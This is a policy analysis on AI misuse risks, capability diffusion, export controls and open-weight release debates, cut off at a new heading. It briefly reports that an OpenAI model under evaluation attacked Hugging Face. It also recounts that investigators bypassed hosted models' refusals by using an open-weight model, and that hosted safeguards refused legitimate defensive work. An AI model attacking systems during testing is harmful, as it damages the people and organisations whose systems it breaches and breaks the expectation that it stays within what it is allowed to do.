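*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

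| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, could prepare in advance and could win up to £1,000. For the second experiment, they also practised against the AI that had beaten them, but they still lost.

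AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human message length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

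In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the control group, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. So persuasion can change what people do as well as what they say, at least when the stakes are small.

The usual defences against AI persuasion look weak. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Media literacy courses, which teach people to question what they read, would take years to reach most adults. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test such courses, but they found that participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Whether participants felt the persuader had lied was almost uncorrelated with the share of false claims in the conversation. AI's lead over human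 persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest provenance marks, which record where an image or video came from, as one defence for elections. The marks could help a journalist expose a fabricated video of a candidate if cameras, editing software and websites all supported them. They would do little in a text conversation, because knowing that a message came from AI doesn't show whether it is true.

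Other obstacles may protect people better than any deliberate defence. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the participants were paid survey volunteers, whereas a campaign would have to persuade strangers to talk to its chatbot for that long. If 1 in 20 did, an effect of 12.9 points on each of them would move average opinion by only about 0.6 points. AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

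The timing can matter more than this average suggests, because an election result stands even after opinions drift back. Bernardi and colleagues mention rerunning an election as a remedy for extreme cases, but nobody would rerun one just because voters had heard persuasive arguments. Even saying what had gone wrong would be hard, since AI also helps charities raise money and can leave voters better informed if its claims are accurate.

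Limiting the length and speed of messages would remove much of AI's advantage, judging by the second experiment. It would also make the model worse at explaining anything. Narrower limits, such as refusing to run covert campaigns or to pose as a voter, would interfere less with ordinary explanations, but a campaign could avoid them by running its own open-weight model.

### The four harms compared

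The entries in the table below are judgements, and those for fraud and intimate images are based more on how the defences work than on measured results.

| | Biological attack | Fraud | Fake intimate images | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act? | DNA companies, governments, health services | Banks, employers, telephone companies, customers | Websites, police, AI services | Websites, schools, election authorities, AI services |
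| Speed of defence | Years for screening rules and vaccines | Days to months for payment checks | Hours to days for removal, once someone reports the image | Quick for labels, years for education |
| Coverage | Low for screening; very uneven for vaccines | Varies between institutions | Incomplete, because copies spread | Unclear, and labels have little effect |
| Reversibility | None for deaths | High for money, lower for distress | Low for the victim | Opinions mostly drift back, but election results stand |
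| Case for restriction | Strong for capabilities that bring an attack within more people's reach | Weak for general writing ability, stronger for voice cloning | Strong for hosted services, though older open models limit the effect | Moderate for covert campaigns, weak for argument in general |

How quickly defenders can respond is a poor guide to how much harm each event can do. Defence is slow against both biological attack and persuasion, but one attack could kill millions of people, while one conversation usually shifts an opinion for a few months. Banks and browser developers can both respond quickly, yet a typical fraud causes a modest loss and a single unpatched browser flaw could expose millions of users. Websites can remove an intimate image within hours, but the victim may still suffer lasting harm.

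A general-purpose model may contribute to all four harms. A developer that hosts its model can, for example, restrict help with dangerous biology while leaving people free to write emails. It largely loses that ability once the weights are public, so good defences against fraud are a poor reason to publish a model's weights if the model would also help someone start an epidemic.

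## What one country's or company's restriction achieves when others do not restrict

A developer can keep a dangerous capability scarce for a time by withholding its model. How long depends partly on the cost of building an equivalent, which falls every year, and partly on whether anyone who builds one gives it away.

### Why a given capability gets cheaper

Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes such falling costs to cheaper computing power and to training methods that need less of it.

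The performance per dollar of AI chips has roughly doubled every two years. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 13 months. Together, these trends halve the cost of training a model to a given level of performance about every six months. At these rates, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $26 million in a year and $7 million in two years. Given the uncertainty about training methods alone, the two-year figure could be anywhere from $2 million to $14 million.

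At the central rate, a company with $50 million to spend could match the $100 million model after six months. A company with $10 million would have to wait 21 months, and a group with $1 million would have to wait nearly three and a half years. All of them would also need skilled engineers. Pilz and colleagues think leading developers increasingly keep their best methods secret, which would make the wait longer.

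The same trends also help the leading companies. Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, in which a given capability becomes cheaper, and a performance effect, in which a given budget buys better results. By the time a smaller company matches last year's best model, the biggest spenders have usually built a better one. New dangers therefore tend to appear first in the models of a few large companies. Defenders who can use those models may find weaknesses before attackers with older models do. This advantage shrinks when further improvements in models add little. It may also be of little help in biotechnology, where a strong model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design.

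### How a capability spreads

A capability can reach most people before they can afford to train a model that has it. A developer may publish a model's weights, which removes the training cost for everyone else, or a spy or criminal may steal them. Another company may also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. This can be much cheaper than training from scratch because the stronger model supplies worked answers to learn from. Kembery gives the example of Microsoft's small Phi models, which were trained partly on textbook-style questions written by GPT-3.5. They matched or beat some models about twice their size.

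The entries in this table are judgements about what each route requires.

| Route | What the recipient needs | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent development | Chips, money and engineers | Chip controls; secrecy about training methods |
| Published weights | Computers that can run the model | A decision by every capable developer not to publish |
| Theft | A way into the developer's systems | Better security |
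| Distillation | Many outputs from the stronger model, and a model to train | Limits on who can use the stronger model; checks for bulk copying |

A developer that withholds its model keeps its weights unpublished and makes the model harder to distill. It can do little to stop others from developing similar models independently or a competitor from publishing an equivalent.

### How far open-weight models trail

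The gap between the best closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model at the time was not clearly better than it. That date was four months earlier on average.

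AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, compares the release dates of models with similar cyberattack skills. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October, is that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, is six to seven months behind on cyber skills.

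| Source and date | What it measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability since 2023 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability in 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber skills | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
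| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

The tests and models differ too much for the table to show a steady trend. Epoch AI also thinks its May estimate could be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

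Other government tests suggest that the remaining gap matters. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed US models. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

Even so, a model that is several months behind can do serious damage. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Restricting Mythos Preview could not prevent this kind of attack, but Mozilla could make it harder by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them.

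### A twelve-month limit with a four-month substitute

Suppose a developer withholds a model from everyone for twelve months, and another company publishes an adequate substitute after four. Attackers who can use the substitute wait only four months, while defenders who can't use it, perhaps because they lack the staff or their employer forbids foreign models, wait all twelve. Commey's model of release decisions depends on the same difference in waiting times.

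Suppose attackers with the capability cause 10 units of damage a month, or 6 if defenders have it too, and that these defenders can't use the substitute. The table shows the total harm over the first twelve months.

| Policy | Months 1 to 4 | Months 5 to 12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Withhold from everyone for 12 months | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Withhold from everyone for 4 months | 0 | 48 | 48 |
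| Withhold for 12 months, but give defenders access at once | 0 | 48 | 48 |

Withholding the model from everyone for the full year is worse than releasing it immediately, because attackers have the capability for eight months while defenders don't. A four-month limit avoids this problem, but the developer would have to guess when the substitute will appear. Giving defenders access immediately removes the need to guess, but the benefit depends on how many defenders the programme reaches. If it reaches only half, the total might rise to about 64.

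The example also treats all attackers alike. Some may be unable to find or run the substitute, and for them the limit still lasts twelve months.

### From needing adaptation to dropping restriction

If a capability will reach attackers whatever one developer or country does, society will eventually need defences against it, and how soon depends on how long that developer's or country's limit holds. Even people who favour strict limits have good reason to invest in adaptation as a fallback, because they can't be sure that anyone else will adopt those limits.

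*You Can't Export-Control the Future*, by the US law and economics think tank ICLE, argues that as open-weight models mature, policy should rely less on denying chips to rivals and more on protecting the systems through which people use AI. ICLE expects the result to look more like fraud prevention than nonproliferation. But it also wants providers to monitor how people use their models, and a provider that closes an abuser's account is restricting access. ICLE's proposal therefore still includes restriction, aimed more at abusive users and less at rivals' access to chips.

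The need for defences doesn't by itself make a restriction pointless. Anyone who wants to drop the restriction also has to show that its drawbacks outweigh the benefit of the delay it brings, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

A delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders can act quickly, as Mozilla did with Firefox, but it would make little difference where defences change slowly, as with old hospital equipment or DNA screening rules. Pilz and colleagues argue that society's defences depend on how much time passes between a large developer discovering a harmful capability and malicious users gaining access to it. They want governments to arrange for developers to share what they find, so that defenders can use this time.

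Followers may also rely on training their models on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Suppose a follower takes four months to catch up when it can do this and nine when it can't. Anyone judging from the usual four-month gap would expect withholding the next model to gain four months, when it would gain nine. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 is weak at writing exploits. That would make sense if the US models refuse most requests for exploits, leaving few answers to copy.

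Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, which provides a partial test of whether one company's restriction slows others. Open-weight models usually take six to seven months to match the cyber capabilities of leading closed models, so at that pace an equivalent to Mythos Preview would appear in October or November 2026. A much longer wait would suggest that withholding the model had slowed other developers, but it could also mean that this jump in capability was harder to match than earlier ones. An early arrival might reflect copying from Anthropic's later models.

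The cost of running a large model is a limited obstacle to using it. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* lists Kimi K3 among models with at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Even at one byte each, they would fill about 2,000 gigabytes, far more than a home computer's memory can hold. Most users would have to rent computing power or pay a company that hosts the model, and the company could turn away suspicious customers. But hosted models are cheap to use. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that a long attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year. The need for expensive hardware therefore delays casual users by perhaps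 a year and hardly hinders well-funded groups.

Finally, the fallback argument assumes that others won't restrict, but they might if they reached an agreement. Suppose five developers have a dangerous capability, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of publishing its weights within a year. The chance that at least one publishes is 67 percent. If one developer commits to withholding its weights, the chance falls only to 59 percent. But if four have already committed, a commitment by the fifth lowers the chance from 20 percent to zero. In this example, each developer's restriction achieves more when more of the others also restrict. A limit that achieves little alone may therefore be worth keeping as part of an agreement, or as a step towards one.

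### American controls on chips and models

The United States has mostly tried to slow independent development. In October 2022, it restricted exports to China of chipmaking equipment and the most powerful chips for training language models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek*). Such controls work best when a dangerous capability needs a large, visible cluster of chips. Kembery expected smaller models and training spread across many sites to weaken these controls.

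It is hard to say how much the chip controls have achieved. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that leading Chinese AI founders think a shortage of computing power leaves China roughly two years behind the United States. The gap in published test results is much smaller, but nobody can know what it would have been without the controls. Cheung and Wang also think China supports open weights partly because of this shortage. If they are right, restricting chips has encouraged the spread of AI through open-weight models.

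On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department went beyond chips and required a licence for any foreign person to use two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Khawam explains that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide. This cut off American defenders as well as foreign attackers. The government had removed the controls by early July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026).

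Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the directive and advertised it as a model that anyone could download and run. Lawfare presents this release, and others that followed, as a deliberate response to American policy. Z.ai must have trained the model well before June, so the directive could only have affected the release's timing and marketing. Still, customers who have just lost a hosted model have a clear reason to prefer one that nobody can switch off.

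American oversight of open-weight models is looser. In August, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* described a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, which reportedly did not yet cover open-source ones. The government did test two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, through CAISI, but a test after the weights are public can only warn defenders.

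Some US officials have reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and doesn't think one would be useful. A ban on American use would not stop a foreign attacker, and it would deny defenders the kind of model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in.

### Whether open release is receding

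The leading open-weight models in the recent tests all come from Chinese companies, so Chinese policy strongly affects how quickly a capability spreads. In July, FDD reported that Beijing was considering export controls on AI models that would mirror the US measure from June. China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring their public release.

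The ministry published draft rules on 16 October and is taking public comments until 15 November. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 40 technologies in the draft, 23 of which concern AI. The rules would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26. Exporters have to register any transfer of these technologies immediately, even before the rules become final. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists the technical thresholds for models, which include 2 trillion parameters, 10²⁶ training calculations and a place in the world's top ten on relevant rankings.

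CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes China's draft export controls on AI technology in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing embrace of open-weight models. The exemptions make it uncertain how much the controls would restrict the release of these models. *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the ministry as saying that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Open-source projects would qualify for automatic licences, which let an export go ahead once the company registers it. If the government grants these licences routinely, companies could keep publishing weights much as they do now. If it refuses them for the most capable models, the result would resemble the tiered system that Cheung and Wang described in August, in which basic models circulate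 freely and the most sensitive stay in China.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through a provider's online interface. Foreigners could therefore keep using a Chinese model on terms its provider can change, while the weights might stay in China. This seems a better way to prevent misuse than the American directive, which cut off access to models whose provider could already refuse requests and close accounts.

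The Commerce Ministry says it fears that non-state actors could use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The US government gave a similar reason for its June directive, so the two countries might agree on at least this concern. Their measures could also reinforce each other without a formal agreement. If Chinese companies published fewer frontier weights, American developers would gain more time by withholding a model, and criminals would probably wait longer for a substitute. Volunteer maintainers and small security teams would also wait longer, unless somebody gave them access.

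## The argument that adaptation justifies freer release

Most people who want AI developers to release capabilities more freely accept that some of those capabilities are dangerous. They think society will reduce the danger more by strengthening its defences than by limiting access. Different advocates stress different parts of the argument, but a full version has five premises:

1. Attackers will soon get a dangerous capability, whatever any one developer or government does.
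2. Keeping it from them for much longer would take increasingly intrusive enforcement, which would do more harm than good.
3. Defenders can use the same capability, and with free access they gain at least as much from it as attackers do.
4. Society can build defences that keep the remaining harm acceptable.
5. Similar tools are already available, so any particular release adds little risk.

On this argument, developers should release capabilities more freely and governments should focus on adaptation. The spread of a capability doesn't by itself justify dropping a limit that still gains useful time, so the conclusion depends heavily on the claims about defenders, defences and existing tools.

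### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor, make the broadest case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it without drastic policies. They oppose nonproliferation, under which they count export controls, licences to build powerful models and bans on open weights.

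One objection to nonproliferation is that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become ever stricter. Another is that a society relying on it has little protection if someone leaks a model's weights. Concentration also creates risks. If most applications depended on a few companies' models, a flaw in one model could affect every application built on it, much as worms in the 2000s exploited the widespread use of Microsoft Windows.

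In a 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's risks justify extraordinary government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs.

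Kapoor and Narayanan mainly compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even access to hosted ones, and it might have to restrict the next dual-use technology too. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask supporters of restriction where they would stop.

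They also point out that the US government once tried to restrict encryption, which later became the basis of online banking. This precedent supports their case less than it seems to, because encryption mainly protects the person using it, while a model that finds flaws helps whoever runs it.

Their argument is strong against trying to keep a capability scarce indefinitely but much weaker against a short delay. They largely concede this, accepting that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare and that limits on access might help in the short run. The danger of relying on a single chokepoint is a good reason to build other defences, but a government can build them while a limit is in place.

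Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the US government's efforts on resilience have been "underwhelming". Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company almost alone. Their preferred policy therefore depends on investment that they say has mostly not happened. They point out that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but without public money, the hospitals and schools at risk would often have to pay for it themselves.

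In 2025 they stated a similar condition for software, arguing that automated flaw-finding tends to favour defenders and that restricting it would be counterproductive unless that balance changed. A year later they thought AI might upset the balance again. If it does, even for a year or two, their reasoning allows a temporary restriction.

### Models that defenders can run themselves

Other advocates, such as the security researcher Joshua Saxe, put more weight on what defenders need. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (1 July 2026), Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check software with AI before they release it. He also thinks defenders have more to gain from AI, because it adds less to the abilities of skilled, well-funded attackers, who can already break into almost any organisation.

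Saxe proposes that developers of closed models make their best cyber capabilities widely available, while monitoring use and responding quickly to abuse. Saxe also proposes that American companies publish stronger open-weight models.

The reasons for the two proposals are quite different. Saxe expects attackers to avoid closed models because providers watch for abuse and block it. That argument supports a particular kind of restriction and doesn't apply to published weights, which nobody monitors. He acknowledges that stronger open-weight models would give attackers more capability, but he thinks it would be worse if companies in democracies came to depend on Chinese models, which could be running commands on their servers. His case for open weights therefore rests mainly on the danger of foreign control, and it is much weaker if that danger is small.

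Saxe also cites the absence of any crisis so far. Attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for several years without transforming their methods. Later in July, however, the security company Sysdig said it had documented the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI agent (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). One such case is far from a crisis, but it makes the absence of a crisis so far weaker evidence about the future.

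In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter published on 24 July, a group of companies argue that attackers will use advanced AI and that defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to attacks. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, while many independent teams can examine and improve an open-weight model. They concede that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, but they oppose a ban and want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms".

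There were 25 signatories at first, and Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. By 3 August there were more than 270, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. Many signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. Shepard (2026) points out in Fortune that wider use of open-weight models could increase chip sales for companies such as Nvidia. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since it sells access to closed models. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* quotes Anthropic's head of international business, Guillaume Princen, as saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition".

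The letter's comparison with open-source software holds only partly. When developers repair a flaw in a web browser, users install the repair because it protects them. A safeguard in an AI model, however, limits what the user can do. If researchers find a way around the safeguard and the developer publishes a better version, attackers can keep the old one.

### Why Hugging Face used an open-weight model

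The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has become the standard example of a defender who needed open weights, but some accounts of it are misleading. Cybernews, for example, reports technology executive Philip Rathle's claim that Hugging Face used open models because it couldn't access frontier models that were capable enough.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), however, the company's investigators had access to hosted frontier models and turned to an open-weight one only after safeguards blocked their requests. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) gives the same explanation. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the hosted models as Claude Opus and Fable, although Hugging Face did not name them. Rathle's claim is therefore wrong if it means that closed models were unavailable, but the company couldn't use them for this work.

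Investigators then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. Running it on their own machines also kept stolen credentials and other sensitive data inside the company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have their own capable model ready before an attack, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

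Because the obstacle was a refusal, providers could also address it by verifying defenders and relaxing the safeguards for them. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Anthropic's version of the programme doesn't cover its Fable 5 model, according to *How OpenAI hacked Hugging Face* by PromptArmor, a security vendor. Customers who use Fable 5 also have to let Anthropic log their interactions and have people review them. Verified access could therefore solve the problem of refusals but not that of confidentiality.

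The case supports giving defenders access to some capable open-weight model. It gives less support to publishing the weights of the best models, because GLM-5.2 was sufficient even though it was months behind the frontier in cyber skills.

The attack also shows a limit of restricting access. OpenAI (2026) describes it as an incident during its own evaluation of models, so keeping those models off the market would not have prevented it. Advocates of freer release can fairly cite this as a case where society needed defences against a model still under test, but advocates of restriction can also cite it as a reason for tighter control over development and testing.

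### The marginal-risk test

Forlini quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, as concluding from the attack that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". This is a simple form of the argument from marginal risk, which compares what a release would let people do with what they can already do.

The argument took its present form in a paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were responding to studies that showed an open model could help with something harmful, but not that it helped more than a search engine or a closed model would. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their test:

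1. Specify the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Assess the existing risk without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Adaptation enters the test twice, because the analyst must assess both existing defences and possible new ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied the test to two harms. They found that open models then added little risk of cyberattack, and that defenders had several ways to respond, including with AI. For fake intimate images, the added risk was considerable and good defences seemed hard to build. These results describe the models of early 2024, so the cyberattack finding doesn't show how much risk a model much better at finding software flaws would add. The test also doesn't weigh the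 added risk against the benefits of a release, and its creators warn that it is not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model.

Developers have since adopted the idea widely but applied it inconsistently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers variously compare new models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. The choice of baseline can decide the result. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, on practical knowledge relevant to biological threats. Other leading open-weight models performed about as well, so by that comparison the release added little. But the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's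 estimate for human experts, which is a reason for concern about all of them together.

Some companies' policies go further and allow them to reduce their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general but criticises this use of it.

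### Many small additions

Successive releases can each add little risk but a great deal together. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces this problem to the choice between two baselines. A pre-AI baseline compares each new model with a world without modern AI, while a post-AI baseline compares it with the most dangerous models already available.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 percent a year without AI, and each of ten releases adds half a percentage point. A rule permits any release that leaves the risk no more than one point above the baseline.

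| Release | Yearly chance of attack afterwards | Increase over post-AI baseline | Increase over pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Second | 2.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Third | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Tenth | 6.0% | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |

All ten releases pass with a post-AI baseline, and the yearly risk rises sixfold, but the third release fails with a pre-AI baseline. Ziosi and colleagues warn that developers using moving baselines may not notice such a rise. They mention a European transport principle that a new system should be at least as safe as existing ones. That principle can keep total risk steady when a new train replaces an old one, but a new open-weight model adds its risk to that of the older models people have already downloaded.

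Defenders of the post-AI baseline have a good reply when an eleventh developer's model merely matches the tenth's. Withholding it would prevent no attacks, because attackers can use the tenth's, but would deny people any benefits it offers. Defences may also improve enough between releases to offset the risk each model adds. Total risk then need not rise, although someone would have to measure it to know.

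The reply works for one developer that can't influence the others, but not for a government making a rule for all of them. In a discussion of the forum post *Marginal risk is BS*, one participant suggested that, with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another disputed this, and the answer depends on how much the risks overlap. If three developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the total is about 3 percent and each accounts for roughly a third. If each has an 80 percent chance, the total is 99.2 percent, and it falls only to 96 percent if one developer stops. Each could then truthfully say that stopping alone would make little difference, although the danger would disappear if all three stopped.

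Published weights often resemble the second case, because an attacker needs only one suitable model. The marginal-risk test is therefore easier to pass for a developer that releases a capability others have already published than for the first developer to publish it.

### Access is not deployment

The claim that defenders gain as much as attackers assumes that defenders use the capability. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves explain why this can be slow. In their account of AI's economic effects, they stress that adoption means using software, not just having access to it. They cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Organisations have to change how they work before they benefit, and hospitals have good reason to be cautious.

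Attackers face fewer of these delays. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. This makes their two positions harder to combine. If AI spreads slowly through hospitals and power companies, free access may help attackers for years before it helps those defenders much.

Saxe replies that defenders will move quickly because they are already losing. But many of the weaknesses he wants them to fix are old, such as missing two-factor authentication and software with known flaws. The remedies have existed for years and don't require a frontier model. Many organisations still haven't applied them, which suggests that they lack staff, money or attention more than access to AI.

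For the same reason, the defenders with the fewest resources are likely to gain last. Hugging Face had engineers, computing power and an AI system that had already flagged the intrusion. A rural hospital could legally download the same model but might have nobody to run it. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise this and want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and small businesses. The July letter's policy requests include more computing power for startups and researchers, but no money for defenders with few resources.

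Free access can still help poorer defenders indirectly. A browser developer or security company can use a model to protect millions of customers who never use it themselves, though this does little to protect equipment that each owner has to repair.

### Releases that can't be undone

Anyone who recommends open release but is unsure where AI is heading faces a particular problem, because a released model can't be recalled. Narayanan and Kapoor put open releases in a separate category of resilience measures that would help if AI remains a normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course, but a government that changed course could only stop future releases.

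The July letter's preference for protections based on demonstrated harm has a similar problem, because evidence of harm may appear only after a model's weights are public. Waiting for proof is therefore much riskier with open-weight models, which the signatories want to protect, than with hosted ones.

A marginal-risk assessment made at the time of release can miss risks from capabilities that users add later. Tse and colleagues add that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get around a model's safeguards. They suggest deciding in advance what would trigger a new assessment, although a new assessment would come too late to change the release of weights already published.

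Advocates can reply that some restrictions also have lasting effects. For example, companies that build their systems around Chinese models may not switch when an American one appears. But a government can usually lift a restriction that proves too strict, even if it can't recover every lost opportunity.

### Freer access with and without monitoring

These advocates would keep different limits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks government restriction currently poses a greater risk than open models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has opposed any US policy that would restrict open models on safety grounds. *When guardrails go wrong* also criticizes the refusals Hugging Face met, but accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests.

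| Advocate | Hosted models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Accept testing before release and perhaps a short delay | Favour release, cautiously |
| Saxe | Wide access, with monitoring and action against abusers | More and stronger American releases |
| Signatories of the July letter | No specific proposal | No ban; protections based on demonstrated harm |
| Hugging Face | Keep safeguards, but address the refusal of defenders' requests | Defenders should have one ready |
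| Sacks | No limits on tasks that Chinese models already perform | No specific proposal in his comment |

People who want wide but monitored access to closed models are arguing that adaptation allows looser restriction. The provider can still tighten the terms of access if defences turn out to be weaker than expected, so a good record of patching might be enough to justify a trial.

Publishing a dangerous model's weights without effective safeguards requires much more confidence in society's defences, which would have to cope with every later use of the model, including uses its developer didn't foresee. The argument is most convincing when an equally capable open-weight model already exists, because the new release adds little danger. But the release also helps defenders less, since they can already download the existing model.

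## The argument that adaptation works only alongside restriction

Many people who want limits on AI also want better defences, but they expect those defences to fail without some restriction. They disagree about what the restriction is for. Some want a delay of months or a few years so that society can prepare. Others want to keep certain capabilities away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely. Others worry most about harms that nobody could recover from, including the loss of human control over AI, and want to limit what developers build.

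### Buying time to adapt

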